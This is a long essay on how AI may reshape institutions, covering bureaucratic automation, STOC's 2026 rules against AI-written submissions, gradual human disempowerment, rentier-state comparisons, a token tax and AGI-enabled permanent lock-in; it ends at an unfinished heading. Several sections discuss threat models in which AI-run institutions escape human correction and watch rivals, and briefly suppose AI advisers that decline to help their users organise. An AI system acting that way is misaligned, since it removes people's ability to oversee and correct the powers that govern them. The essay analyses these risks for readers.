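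Government departments also work from summaries, and some enthusiasts think AI could replace much of a department. They think the main problem with bureaucracy is that orders lose some of their meaning at each level they are passed down, and that software would carry them out exactly. In 2025, shortly before he became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Dean Ball wrote that managers would soon be able to give an order and have up to millions of agents readily obey it.

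Farrell and Shalizi believe that such ideas helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is one anecdote, and Farrell and Shalizi stress that the cutbacks had many causes. They also cite an April 2025 report in Wired that DOGE had put a college student in charge of using AI to rewrite regulations.

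If such beliefs did influence the cuts, officials removed part of the old system because they expected a replacement, whereas factory owners kept their shafts and belts until they had seen a better arrangement work. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages don't account for an institution that changes before the technology does. The cuts also affect how rules change, because the experts who leave help draft regulations, check them and tell ministers when they won't work. Their influence passes to the political leadership and to whoever runs the software, even if the software turns out to be poor.

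Farrell and Shalizi's best argument against replacing officials with AI is that officials spend much of their time weighing conflicting goals. In the first half of the twentieth century, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Greater intelligence can help predict what each choice would sacrifice, but it can't determine how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. An AI system can make that choice, but it would be making a political decision that someone would have to answer for.

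Another of their arguments is weaker. They say that statistical models do well on typical cases by doing worse on unusual ones, so a language model that summarises thousands of public comments on a proposed rule may leave out the one comment that reports a problem nobody had foreseen. That risk is real, but it depends on how the agency uses the model. An agency could tell the model to pass anything odd to a person, although this would work only if the agency still employed an official experienced enough to recognise such a comment.

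AI may not give leaders the control they hope for. China's central government used to judge provincial officials largely by economic growth, so officials learned to manipulate the figures. If Beijing relies on AI-written reports instead, local officials can manipulate the documents the AI reads. Police states have a further difficulty, because people who are afraid to protest leave few signs from which software could learn to predict protests. Farrell and Shalizi make only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracy with AI will be harder to control than its supporters hope and its critics fear. They admit that a complex description will nearly always be more accurate than a bold forecast, but often less useful.

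Their comparison with wheat grades does suggest a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits don't account for. Farmers could at least see the grades, but a citizen whose application fails because of something a model left out may not be able to say what it was, and neither may the official in charge. People can hardly campaign to change a rule that nobody can state, so influence over it passes to the organisations that build and adjust the model.

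### What electrification changed slowly

Electrification changed how institutions evolved, so AI could too, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and AI takes forty years to transform the economy.

At first, town and city governments regulated the companies that supplied electricity. Large power stations and long transmission lines were cheaper, but they crossed municipal boundaries. David and Wright describe political changes that let the companies largely escape local regulation. States took over the regulation of prices, and holding companies controlled networks that covered whole regions. This shifted authority over the rules, which is a bigger change than amending them. A resident who disliked the price of electricity now had to influence a state commission, where a regional company was a much stronger opponent than at the town hall.

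The new factories also gave owners more choice about where to build. A single-storey plant takes up more land than a tall one with the same floor space, which favours the edge of a city over its centre. A worker's mistake could now interrupt a whole line of linked machines, so employers valued reliable, long-serving workers more. Fewer workers changed jobs, and firms raised their hiring standards. The immigration laws also contributed to both changes, for reasons that had little to do with electricity.

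*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for jumping from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives let AI make most of their big decisions, and objects to calling that normal. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they have always counted electricity as normal, and that the guide says the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. But they would then concede the critics' main point about institutions, because a company whose directors approve whatever its AI recommends has changed who governs it, however slowly the habit formed.

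Slow change gives people more time to object, and forty years leaves room for many elections on the subject. But the people who lose from the change may not be able to use that time. According to the IMF essay, which draws on the work of the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated. Wages eventually caught up, but too late for many of the people who had worked in the first factories.

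## A computer science conference that rewrote its rules in 2026

Between one annual meeting and the next, the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed how they select papers. American factories, by comparison, took about forty years to reorganise around the electric motor. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where a committee reviews the papers and authors give talks on the accepted ones. A STOC paper can help its author get a job.

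### From 800 papers to 1,665

STOC received about 800 submissions for 2025 and 2026, according to its explanation of the new rules. This must be 800 for each year, because the programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, based on growth at other conferences. Submissions to two other theory conferences had risen by 50 and 66 percent in a year, and those to the machine-learning conference ICLR had tripled to 60,000. After the deadline of 2 November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers.

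The committee acted because people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. It feared having too many papers to discuss properly. It also expected more mediocre papers, since researchers in the field usually hold back weak work but outsiders may not know the standard. And a talk is little use to an audience if the speaker can't answer basic questions.

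An extreme example came in October, after the committee had announced its rules, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper proving it unreadable without help from AI.

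Submissions appear to have risen less sharply in other fields. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimated that 25 to 50 percent of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by summer 2026, but found a less dramatic rise in submissions to conferences and journals. Theory may be more exposed because a theory paper can consist almost entirely of proofs, while many economists still have to collect data.

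### Five papers, a name and a video

Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions carry their authors' names, which STOC had removed in 2023, and the organisers post every paper publicly. The committee wants authors to stand behind finished work. Because the papers are public, reviewers can also put them into an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

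The most unusual rule requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. According to STOC's instructions, AI may help with the slides, but an author must give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be below 1,665. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk.

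Watching all the videos would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee expects reviewers to use the videos mainly when they suspect the authors don't understand their own paper. Even an unwatched video may deter such authors, as long as they think somebody might watch it.

In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) writes that STOC began asking authors for recorded talks in 2020 because of the pandemic, and that she spends half a week on each of hers. Under the new rules, a recording can count against a paper before the committee accepts it.

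### What a finished paper used to show

A paper used to be evidence about its author as well as its subject. Economists call such evidence a signal, and it works only if people who lack the quality it is meant to show find it much harder to produce.

Suppose a paper brings its author reputation and job prospects worth 6 units of time and effort. Writing it takes an expert 2 units and a non-expert 12, because the non-expert must learn the field first, so only experts submit. If AI cuts both figures to 0.5, everyone gains by submitting, and a paper no longer shows who is an expert. If the author must then also explain the paper, which takes an expert 0.5 units and a non-expert 8, once again only experts gain by submitting.

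| Situation | Expert's total cost | Expert's net gain | Non-expert's total cost | Non-expert's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 4 | 12 | −6 |
| AI writes the paper | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| AI writes the paper, the author explains it | 1 | 5 | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| AI also helps the non-expert to explain it | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The situation in the second row can't last, because readers would notice and lower the reward. If only a quarter of authors were experts and readers cut the reward in proportion, it would fall from 6 to 1.5. Non-experts would keep submitting, because 1.5 still exceeds the cost of 0.5, but an expert's gain would have dropped from 4 to 1. Experts therefore have a strong interest in a new test, and they were the ones voting at STOC.

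In this example, the explanation keeps non-experts out as long as it costs them more than 5.5. If AI lowers that cost to 4, as in the last row, everyone submits again.

### If AI helps with the explanation

A non-expert could reduce that effort by faking the talk. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that generating a convincing video of an author would be prohibitively expensive "at least for now", and that viewers would probably notice someone reading out an AI-written script. Neither obstacle looks permanent, and the price of generating such a video may become trivial within a year.

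The other way is to use AI to learn the material. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Such rewriting also weakens another of the committee's tests. STOC's call for papers warns that the committee may reject obscurely presented papers, but an author can ask AI for a clear version without understanding the paper.

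Moshkovitz studied the proof with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that she was giving whiteboard talks on it within weeks. This is good evidence that AI helps experts explain a bewildering proof, but much weaker evidence that it helps beginners.

If beginners can learn enough in a week to give a good talk, the video will no longer keep them out, and the committee will still have too many papers. But the speakers at STOC will know what they are talking about, which will solve the problem with presentations. If beginners fake the talk instead, the committee will still have both problems.

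Answers to live questions are harder to fake than a recording. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that an editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asked authors what problem their paper addressed, what a symbol meant and which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract, and they couldn't answer. But 1,665 interviews would take the committee far more time than occasionally using a video, and an author on a video call could read answers from a second screen.

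### Who loses under the new rules

Fortnow approved of ending anonymity but worried about several other rules. The cap may hurt students whose adviser is active, because an adviser who writes one paper with each of eight students can be an author on only five of those papers. Judging the videos may disadvantage people who aren't native speakers of English and reinforce unconscious bias. The committee says that it evaluates the paper and not the video, but it can also reject a paper for a poor talk, which makes that hard to guarantee.

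Named submissions could also make reviewers rely more on reputation. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) explains a model by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell that describes a similar effect in hiring. As AI makes applications less informative, employers give more weight to work experience, which most hurts people who suit the job but have no experience. In the model, a cheap extra test before the full assessment can give some of them another chance, provided it reveals something new. A video could give an unknown theorist the same kind of chance.

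CVPR, a large computer vision conference, has gone further in relying on experience. Each author may submit up to 25 papers, but only one of them may have no author who has previously published at a listed venue. The stated reason is that such papers bring no author qualified to review others' work in return. The rule is easy to enforce and hard to get around with AI, but it also limits talented newcomers working alone.

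### Three papers for a job application

In a statement quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), a group of theory faculty has instead proposed that hiring committees change what they reward. Departments would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. Departments would also test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for example in a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

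Under this rule, a fourth recent paper adds nothing to an application, so a candidate has no reason to write one just to lengthen a publication list, even if it costs only 0.5 to produce. The limit would therefore hold up better than the video as AI improves, though it can't show whether the candidate understands the three papers. The interview has to test that, which is practical because a department interviews only a few people.

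The July 2026 cutoff favours older researchers, who can submit everything they wrote before then, while somebody who started a doctorate that autumn can submit only three works. The proposal exempts earlier papers from the limit because they are still fairly good evidence of skill.

The idea is less radical in Europe. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch funding agencies also judge applicants on a small selection. Mathematicians are considering a larger change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less credit for being first to prove a result when AI can easily supply the proof, and more for turning AI-made proofs into readable mathematics. It also suggests that job applications might include explanatory videos.

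Other evidence about job candidates is becoming less reliable. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Fortnow expects people to word such statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once a job depends on them. He adds that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated.

### Why STOC could act within one cycle

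A year earlier, AI had seemed useful mainly for helping authors. STOC's *Experimental Program* for 2026 offered them feedback from a Gemini-based tool that could find mistakes before the deadline. By September 2026, the committee had announced most of the new rules for 2027.

The change needed few people's permission. The committee voted, and the executive committee of SIGACT, the professional group that oversees STOC, approved. Political scientists call a body that can block a change a veto point. If each veto point independently has an 80 percent chance of approving a proposal, the proposal has a 64 percent chance of passing two of them but only a 26 percent chance of passing six. Each body also takes time to decide.

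The yearly cycle helped too. The committee calls its rules experiments, and next year's conference can drop any that fail. Authors who dislike the rules can submit to another conference. The committee even revised one rule while the call for papers was open. It had required authors to post their papers on arXiv, the main public server for research papers in computer science and mathematics, but arXiv then limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October. That would have caused difficulty for anyone submitting five papers, so the organisers now post the papers themselves.

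The new rules were an ordinary amendment, but a larger change could come through reviewing. The committee wants AI to support reviewers' judgement rather than replace it. With twice as many papers, though, reviewers will be tempted to rely on AI more. If they do, whoever builds the models will gain some influence over which research succeeds.

STOC was also quick because it consulted relatively few people. Its sister conference, FOCS, is consulting its whole community. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio invite views until 4 January 2027 on whether to adopt similar rules, including a cap and a video. They also ask how to cope with "several generations of substantial improvements within the cycle of one conference", a pace that even yearly revisions to the rules would not match.

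### Larger institutions

arXiv is much larger than STOC and has found the flood harder to control. Its monthly submissions grew from roughly 9,900 in September 2016 to 40,400 in September 2026, as Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, reports. In October, the first month of the cap, it received 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate hardly changed. One month can't show what would have happened without the cap, but a limit on each person does nothing about growth in the number of people who submit.

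Legislatures and courts can't act as quickly as STOC did. A bill may have to pass several committees, two chambers and a president, and judges can still strike it down. A law that survives stays in force until somebody repeals it, so legislators have more reason to argue about it before passing it. Even a regulator with its own rule-making powers can stall, as the SEC did with its audit trail.

If AI lets people write lawsuits almost for free, courts will have fewer ways to respond than STOC does. A court can't refuse a tenant's sixth claim just because she has already filed five, and she usually can't take it to another court. STOC can reject authors who don't understand their own proof, but asking the tenant to explain her claim on video wouldn't help, because she may be owed her deposit even if she doesn't understand housing law.

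## A state that no longer depends on its citizens' work

STOC depends on the researchers who write and review its papers, so it needs rules that they will accept. A government depends on its citizens in much the same way, because they do the country's work, pay its taxes and serve in its army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence without any takeover. Elections would still take place and courts would still sit, but people would slowly lose the means of making governments and companies respond to them.

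The argument doesn't require an AI system that seeks power or an official who breaks the law. That makes it the strongest case for expecting AI to change how institutions evolve, but also hard to test, because the loss would look like a long series of sensible decisions.

### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately influence institutions when they vote, strike, sue or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because an economy that runs on human workers has to keep them healthy and trained, whatever its leaders want. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this unintended influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

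*Gradual Disempowerment* traces how human influence could disappear from the economy, culture and the state. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its output for over a century. So people do most of the work and buy most of what it produces. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she pays for it with her own wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, the wages stop, and companies produce for whoever has the money instead.

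Competition pushes companies to rely less on people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival. Employers must also pay a minimum wage and social contributions for human workers but not for AI systems. Even the expectation of automation can weaken people's position. A student who thinks software will do the accounts by the time she qualifies won't study accounting, and a firm that thinks the same won't train accountants.

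Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs and customs as well as art and media. A belief used to survive only if enough living people held it, which limited how much harm it could do to them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a harmful belief in circulation by themselves. A mild early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly.

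Governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot at their neighbours. A government that taxes AI companies, patrols with drones and drafts its laws with software needs fewer workers, soldiers and police officers. Its laws may also become too complicated for citizens to use without AI.

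Economic power can shape both the government that might correct a bad economy and the public opinion that might correct a bad government. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway both. Fixing one institution can also cause problems in another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can buy coffee again, but they depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them.

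People could end up richer than today and still have little say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and humanity might even die out. This outcome also requires that nobody who still has power is willing and able to prevent it.

### Oil states, rich and poor

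The closest real-world comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from oil or minerals instead of taxes on what their citizens earn. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect. Living on oil gives a government less reason to build schools, because its income depends on getting the oil to a port rather than on how much its citizens earn.

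Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say the curse will be taking hold in other countries if taxes on AI companies and their business customers reach a share of revenue similar to that of oil or mining in these three.

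But Norway and Congo are very different, even though they get almost the same share of revenue from their resources. Norway invests its oil income in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. In Congo, an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The usual explanation is that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after an oil discovery, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

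This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil. So its experience is evidence that good institutions can cope with a moderate dependence on oil. We can't infer from it how they would cope if hardly any revenue came from people's work.

Autocracies differ from one another too. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had a single ruler throughout. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich rulers spend money on the public when they fear a revolt and otherwise keep it for themselves and their allies.

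Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives a similar account of Europe. Carvalho argues that the rich agreed to share wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots, which threatened their safety, and strikes, which stopped their factories. AI could weaken both threats by helping the police suppress dissent and by doing the factories' work. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots. If the robots supply its food, clothes and entertainment, the family no longer has to sell anything, whereas a feudal lord still needed peasants to grow his food. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for.

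Drago and Laine think AI would be a worse curse than oil, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. But the comparison has a weakness that favours workers. Oil states sell to foreigners, most of whom live on wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, the companies that used it would need other customers. Drago and Laine answer that companies, governments and wealthy people could buy from one another, for example to build weapons or settle Mars. That is possible, but such an economy would be very different from one that sells consumer goods such as coffee, and today's companies would lose most of their customers during the transition.

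### A strike against two governments

Suppose a government with a yearly revenue of 100 faces a general strike demanding a concession that would cost it 20. Its response depends on how much of its revenue comes from citizens' work.

| Revenue from citizens' work | Loss from a three-month strike | Loss from a year-long strike | Cost of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |

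In this example, the concession strikers want would cost the government 20 units of revenue. If citizens' work brings in 80 units a year, a three-month strike costs as much as the concession, so a government that expects a longer strike will give in. If their work brings in only 10, even a year-long strike costs half as much as giving in, so the government refuses. Citizens still have the right to strike, but strikes no longer get rules changed, so the rules that survive are increasingly the ones the government would have chosen anyway.

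The example leaves out a lot. A government that can afford a strike may still lose the next election. A court may order it to pay. Soldiers whose parents would benefit from the concession may refuse to clear the streets. Citizens' own AI advisers may also warn them while the figure is still 60 and a strike would still hurt the government.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that some of these protections rest on the same dependence. Drones, unlike soldiers, have no parents, and a court's order has no effect unless officials carry it out. The vote is a stronger protection because people can vote whether or not they work, but it protects them only as long as those who count the votes are honest and those with weapons accept the result.

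The example also leaves out growth. If AI raised revenue from 100 to 1,000, the concession would cost 2 percent of revenue instead of 20 percent, and the government might pay just to avoid trouble. Citizens would then live well, but a later government could withdraw the concession. Drago and Laine similarly argue that rulers who buy off a revolt can always return to repression.

### When automation pays for itself

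Workers also save part of their wages in bank deposits and pension funds, which help finance data centres and robots. By cutting wages, automation could therefore reduce its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when this loss of funding would stop mattering.

Their model, published in October, has three inputs: physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour". Artificial labour does a worker's job, but its owner can buy more of it, as with a machine. Capital owners, AI owners and workers each save a fixed share of their income. The surplus that decides the matter is

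B = savings from capital and AI income − investment needed to continue automating

The investment has to maintain existing equipment and extend automation to new tasks. "Breakaway" occurs once B is zero or higher, because automation could then continue even if workers saved nothing. In the invented example below, owners save 30 percent of their income and workers save 10 percent.

| | Earlier | Later |
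|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 90 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 27 |
| Income from AI | 20 | 39 |
| Wages | 50 | 24 |
| Owners' savings | 15 | 19.8 |
| Workers' savings | 5 | 2.4 |
| Investment needed | 18 | 19 |
| B | −3 | 0.8 |

At first automation needs 18 and owners save only 15, so it can't continue without workers' savings. Later, so much income has moved from wages to AI that owners' savings cover the whole cost, even though output has fallen by a tenth. Output can fall in the model if AI takes over tasks before it is as productive as the people who did them. Edhan and Hellman therefore distinguish whether automation makes an economy richer from whether it can pay for itself.

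Breakaway can happen without full automation, and it can leave workers better or worse off. Adding more AI raises total wages if AI and people work well together, and lowers them if AI can easily replace people. Close to full automation, total wages may collapse while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises, so average pay alone would not show the decline.

Investors who expect wages to fall may also stop relying on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. Workers would then lose this source of influence sooner than expected from the figures for B.

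The model sorts income by its source, not by who receives it. A retired nurse's pension fund dividends count as capital income, so automation could stop depending on wages while still relying on many ordinary people's money. The model also leaves out elections and strikes. It shows how workers could lose one kind of bargaining power, but it does not predict when.

### Advisers, owners and rulers

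Suppose everyone had a capable AI adviser that honestly served their interests. People could ask it how a new law or a change in a company's management would affect their power. Voters would reject laws that threatened their power, and shareholders would refuse to give up control. On this view, gradual disempowerment could happen only if AI systems failed to serve their users, a problem AI researchers already know about.

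But a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Imagine two rival firms whose advisers both predict that people will lose control if AI makes every decision. One firm lets its AI decide anyway, within an hour. The other requires its managers to understand and approve each decision, which takes a week, and it loses its customers. A law could bind both firms, but foreign competitors might ignore it.

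The winning firm still has shareholders, who can keep the profits while AI makes the decisions. Many people already own shares in companies they don't understand. This arrangement works well for people who own a lot of shares but offers little to people who live on wages. AI advisers may also not fully serve their users' interests, because companies and governments build most AI systems. An adviser might explain the problem accurately and then decline to help its user organise against the government that regulates the adviser.

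These points suggest that power is more likely to concentrate in the hands of some people than to be lost by everyone. Somebody has to own the AI companies and command the drones. For all humans to lose power, these people would have to lose it too, and they would have loyal AI to help them keep it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could bring this about, because leaders who refuse to delegate to AI lose to leaders who do, until the economy is too fast and complicated for anyone to direct. That might happen eventually, but it requires many more steps than workers losing their bargaining power.

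Carvalho mostly defends the narrower claim and treats the main question as who will control the people who control AI. The choice of remedy depends on which claim is right. Competition law, which Carvalho recommends, could stop a few companies from dominating, but it wouldn't help if their owners were losing control as well. In both cases, most citizens would have lost influence over how rules change.

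### Resistance, and when it works

In the most detailed critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with almost no resistance, as each loss of influence leads to further losses. People have often resisted in the past. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI.

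Jedlička adds that people act on what they believe about a technology. If the public blames AI for job cuts that bad management caused, it will still organise against AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be good at organising. People whose jobs depend on AI companies would probably defend those companies, which could lead to a long conflict between two large camps.

Personal relationships with AI could lead some people to defend it and others to resist it. In a 2026 experiment that Jedlička describes, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Children who grow up with such companions might defend them as adults. But psychologists have found that people who feel a loss of freedom often fight to get it back, and an AI carer that constantly tells people what to do could provoke that reaction.

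Countries would also respond in different ways. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

The critique introduces the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden break in politics that happens before superhuman AI exists, because people expect it to arrive. If enough people believe the warnings and force governments to limit AI, the warnings won't come true.

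Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why resistance would fail. But the examples show only that resistance is common, not that it works. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. The writers won concessions, but they had bargaining power because studios needed scripts. In the invented strike, the same protest succeeds when 80 units of the government's revenue come from work and fails when 10 do, so its timing matters more than its size. China's example is also less reassuring than it looks, because a party that slows AI down by controlling its citizens more closely does not protect them from a state that can ignore them.

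Jedlička admits that the critique can't be used to predict when any of these forces would become decisive. Disempowerment might continue quietly for a long time before a sudden revolt, and a revolt that fails could strengthen the government. These possibilities are a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but they don't show whether people would end up with more power than Kulveit and colleagues predict.

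### Early signs in the labour market

If human work is losing its value, statistics on jobs and pay should show it early. The clearest signs so far are among people early in their careers. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) cite a 2025 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They report that it found unemployment had risen by 16 percent in early-career jobs exposed to AI, while levels for experienced workers had stayed constant.

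This matches the first stage of what Drago and Laine call "pyramid replacement". They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then to need fewer managers, until AI has replaced people all the way to the top. But an ordinary slump in hiring could look much the same. Many companies hired heavily as the pandemic eased, and interest rates then rose sharply. Newcomers tend to suffer first because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

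The national figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in May 2026 showed no general decline in US employment or pay. But newcomers are a small part of the workforce, so their employment or pay could be falling without changing those figures much.

Long-run figures are also inconclusive. Kulveit and colleagues call the share of US output that goes to workers remarkably stable, while Carvalho cites research that puts it at its lowest since the Great Depression. Even if Carvalho is right, that research dates from 2022, before companies used AI for much office work. The evidence so far suggests that AI may be putting pressure on some kinds of job, especially for people seeking their first one. It doesn't show anything close to a fall from 80 to 10 in what a government earns from its citizens' work, although slow adoption could be delaying part of the effect.

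### A tax on tokens

If wages shrink, revenue from the income tax that pays for schools and pensions will shrink too. One proposed replacement is a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and generate and that AI companies bill for. Irwin and colleagues propose charging a percentage of the price at the point of sale, so a 10 percent rate would raise 10 cents for every dollar a customer spent on tokens.

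AI companies could report too few tokens, so the company that runs the computers would have to check their reports. It would start with tests from outside the model. If these failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and it would inspect the model itself only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues say that every stage still has unsolved technical problems.

The main attraction of taxing AI use is that a country could collect revenue from its residents' use even if it had no AI companies of its own. A tax on profits mostly helps the countries where AI companies report them, which are often tax havens.

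The proposal has a large gap, however. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, because taxing what businesses buy would discourage investment. A student who asked a chatbot about her homework would pay the tax, but a bank that replaced 500 clerks with AI agents would not. The tax would therefore do little to correct the tax system's bias towards software over staff, which is the usual reason for taxing robots.

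Other difficulties are more practical. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a single rate would be unfair, and Irwin and colleagues suggest several rates. People who run a free model on their own computers don't buy tokens, so they wouldn't pay the tax. If the price of a token fell by 90 percent, people would have to use ten times as many for the tax to raise the same amount. Powerful countries with large AI companies might also block the tax.

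Even a token tax that worked perfectly would restore the government's revenue but not its citizens' influence. Suppose the tax brought revenue in the invented example back to 100. The government could afford its pensions, but only 10 of the 100 would depend on citizens' work, and a strike would be as weak as it was before the tax. Irwin and colleagues recognise that a government funded by AI revenue may neglect its people, so they want legislatures to act while governments still have reasons to care.

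Acting early would help more if the law also fixed who receives the money. A constitutional right to a share of the proceeds would be harder to take away than a payment the finance ministry decides on each year. Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful, by building AI that assists workers and by giving everyone control of some AI. This addresses the cause as well as the lost revenue, but it can last only if people with AI can compete with AI working alone.

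### Institutions that never change

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution keep the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Such AI might disprove Edmund Burke's 1790 claim, quoted by Carvalho, that a state unable to change is unable to preserve itself.

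In the past, institutions changed because rulers died, neighbours invaded, subjects rebelled or new technology favoured different values. AI officials wouldn't age. An institution run by them could store its founding goals in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep every copy exact. When it faced a difficult question, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, whose views had had no chance to change, and follow that copy's answer.

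The institution could also let many copies of an AI system vote. If each of three copies made a mistake 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting removes most random mistakes but not a flaw that every copy shares. As a further precaution, the institution could keep its AI systems away from any line of thought that might change their goals, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

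The institution would also need enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together. It could then watch potential rivals closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution. Its goals might be good or bad, such as guaranteeing that people make decisions democratically for ever or forcing everyone to honour a particular religion.

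Finnveden and colleagues claim that this would be possible, but say much less about how likely it is. They also assume that developers will learn to make AI pursue exactly the goals they choose, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Lock-in would be the most extreme change in how institutions evolve, because they would stop evolving. In North's account, change begins when somebody sees a better deal and has the bargaining power to get it. Nobody outside a locked-in institution would have that power. A state that no longer needs workers or soldiers is already partway to lock-in, because rebellion threatens it less. But it would still have foreign rivals, and a worldwide agreement will be hard to reach if countries respond to AI as differently as Jedlička expects.

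Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution that they could never change. But they think the world's values might settle permanently without anyone planning it, if people stopped dying of old age, no major inventions were left to make, and AI could serve any goal equally well.

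## How governments responded to frontier AI models in 2026

On a Friday evening in June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours nobody in the world could use the company's two newest models. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable available. The US government did not depend on AI companies for its tax revenue, and a government that did would hesitate to shut down their best products.

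### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

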